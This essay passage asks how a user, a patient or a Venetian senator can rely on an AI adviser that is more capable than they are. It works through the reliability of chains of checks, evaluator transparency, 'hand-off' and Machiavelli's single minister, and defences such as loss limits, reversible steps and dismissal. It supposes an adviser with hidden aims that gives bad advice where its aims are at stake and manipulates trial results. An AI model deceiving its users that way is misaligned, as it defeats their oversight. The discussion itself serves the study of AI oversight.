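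Human evaluators face the same regress. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that they should publish as much of the evidence behind their verdicts as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgements and see which evaluators were competent. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. The final check would rest with a large group of people with different interests. But in METR's November assessment, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Outsiders therefore had to rely on METR's word more than Cotra would like.

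Even a chain with a firm end gets weaker as it gets longer. Suppose a user trusts an adviser because of a check, trusts that check because of another, and so on through five checks, each of which is sound 95% of the time. If she needs all five and their failures are independent, the chance that the whole chain is sound is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If each of a user's checks is 95% reliable and they fail independently, the chance that every check in a chain is right is about 77% for five checks and about 60% for ten. To be 95% sure of a chain of five, she would need each check to be about 99% reliable. If the failures were not independent, the chance for five checks at 95% reliability could be as low as 75%, when no two ever failed together, and would reach 95% only if they always failed together.

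She can instead have the same five systems check the advice directly, and reject it if any one of them flags a problem. If each misses a serious flaw 5% of the time, independently of the others, all five will miss it about three times in ten million. As with juries, shared mistakes limit the benefit. If 2% of flaws are of a kind that none of the five can detect, at least 2% will get through. This method also rejects more sound advice. If each system wrongly flags 5% of it, again independently, only 77% will pass all five.

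In both arrangements she needs to know where the 95% came from. Someone can measure it on questions with known answers, but these are usually easier than the question she is asking. Estimates by Engels and colleagues suggest that reliability also falls as the gap in ability grows. If she asks an AI system for the figure instead, she then needs to know how reliable that system's answer is.

### The prince with a single minister

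A user who stops checking the AI's advice and always follows it resembles Machiavelli's prince who relies on one very prudent minister. The prince is well advised for a while, then loses his state.

Carlsmith uses *hand-off* for a similar arrangement in AI research, in which humans no longer do anything meaningful to ensure that the work is safe or good. He distinguishes this from using very capable AI researchers that people still supervise. The unwise prince, unlike Petrucci, has handed off in this sense.

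The parallel is imperfect, because Machiavelli assumes that an able man with full control will want the state for himself, and an AI adviser may not. Its developers can also retrain it, which no prince could do to a minister. But its user normally can't, and may lose control even if nobody takes it. A senator who has followed an AI system for twenty years may no longer know anyone who could run the treasury without it. He would then have to keep it, even though he could legally dismiss it.

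There is a respectable argument for surrender all the same. Suppose the adviser is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and the user on 60%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right

(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 93% of the time.

When an AI adviser exceeds its user in every relevant domain, a user who overrules it whenever she feels sure of herself will usually make things worse. If the adviser is sincere, she would do better to let it decide than to supervise it.

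The argument is correct, but it assumes that the 95% applies to the decision she is facing. An adviser with aims different from hers could be right 95% of the time and give bad advice on the decisions that matter most to its aims. The calculation does show that second-guessing each piece of advice is a poor defence. If she can't tell which 5% is bad, she needs protection that doesn't depend on identifying it.

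### Acting on advice one cannot judge

Her simplest protection is to risk only what she can afford to lose. If she would gain G from following good advice and lose L from following bad advice, she should follow it when the chance that it is good is more than L / (G + L). Suppose that a pump costs £30 and a new dishwasher £300. She gains £270 if the pump solves the problem and loses £30 if it doesn't, so the advice is worth following if it has more than a 10% chance of being right, and she hardly needs to judge the adviser. But if defeat would harm Venice a hundred times as much as victory would help it, the senator needs to be more than 99% sure, and nothing in the table can make him that sure.

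This calculation depends on the user's estimate of the worst that could happen, and an adviser could mislead her about that too. A fixed limit on losses is safer. If the doge gives the adviser command of a tenth of the fleet and nothing else, he can directly lose at most those ships, though they could still provoke a war. The limit has to apply to the total he puts at risk before any results come in, because ten ventures that each risk a tenth of the fleet can lose all of it if they share a hidden mistake. Unlike Echenique and Shmaya's test, a limit on losses does not require the principal to have a theory of her own.

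She can also prefer steps she can reverse. A patient can try a drug for a month before committing to an operation. Venice could let French merchants use its harbours for a year before sending soldiers to Milan. Small trials also produce results that nobody would otherwise see. In Babichenko's model, the record lacks such results when a government rejects advice. But a trial is informative only if the harm would appear before it ends. A year of peaceful trade is weak evidence of what the king will do once he holds Milan, and an adviser that wanted the war would make sure the year went well.

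It can also be hard to tell which steps are reversible. A ruler who lets a foreign army into Italy may be unable to make it leave, even if the step looked easy to undo. The user may have to ask the adviser about this as well, though history or a second adviser can often help, because judging whether a step can be undone usually takes less knowledge than judging whether the plan is good. Waiting can be irreversible too, as when a tumour spreads while the patient puts off having it removed.

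The last protection is the power to dismiss the adviser, which requires some preparation. The user needs a replacement that does not share the adviser's faults, so another copy of the same model won't do. She must be able to manage during the change, which means keeping some people in practice and some records outside the adviser's control. She also has to recognise when to dismiss the adviser. She can decide this in advance by writing down results that would justify dismissal and that she can see for herself, such as a French garrison in a town where the treaty allows none.

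If that happens, the adviser may have an excellent explanation. It may even be true, but she cannot tell. She could therefore give the decision to somebody who has the list and has not spoken to the adviser, though she will sometimes lose a good adviser this way. Petrucci would not have needed such a rule, because he could have judged Venafro's explanation himself.

These precautions suit the patient better than the senator. She can stop taking the drug if it makes her ill, though she will never know whether it prevented a stroke. He has to vote on the alliance by a set date, and if he votes against it, France may find another partner and attack Milan. He can still keep part of the army at home and refuse to let French troops into Venetian fortresses. If the adviser objects that this will make the alliance fail, he will have to decide whether to believe the adviser.
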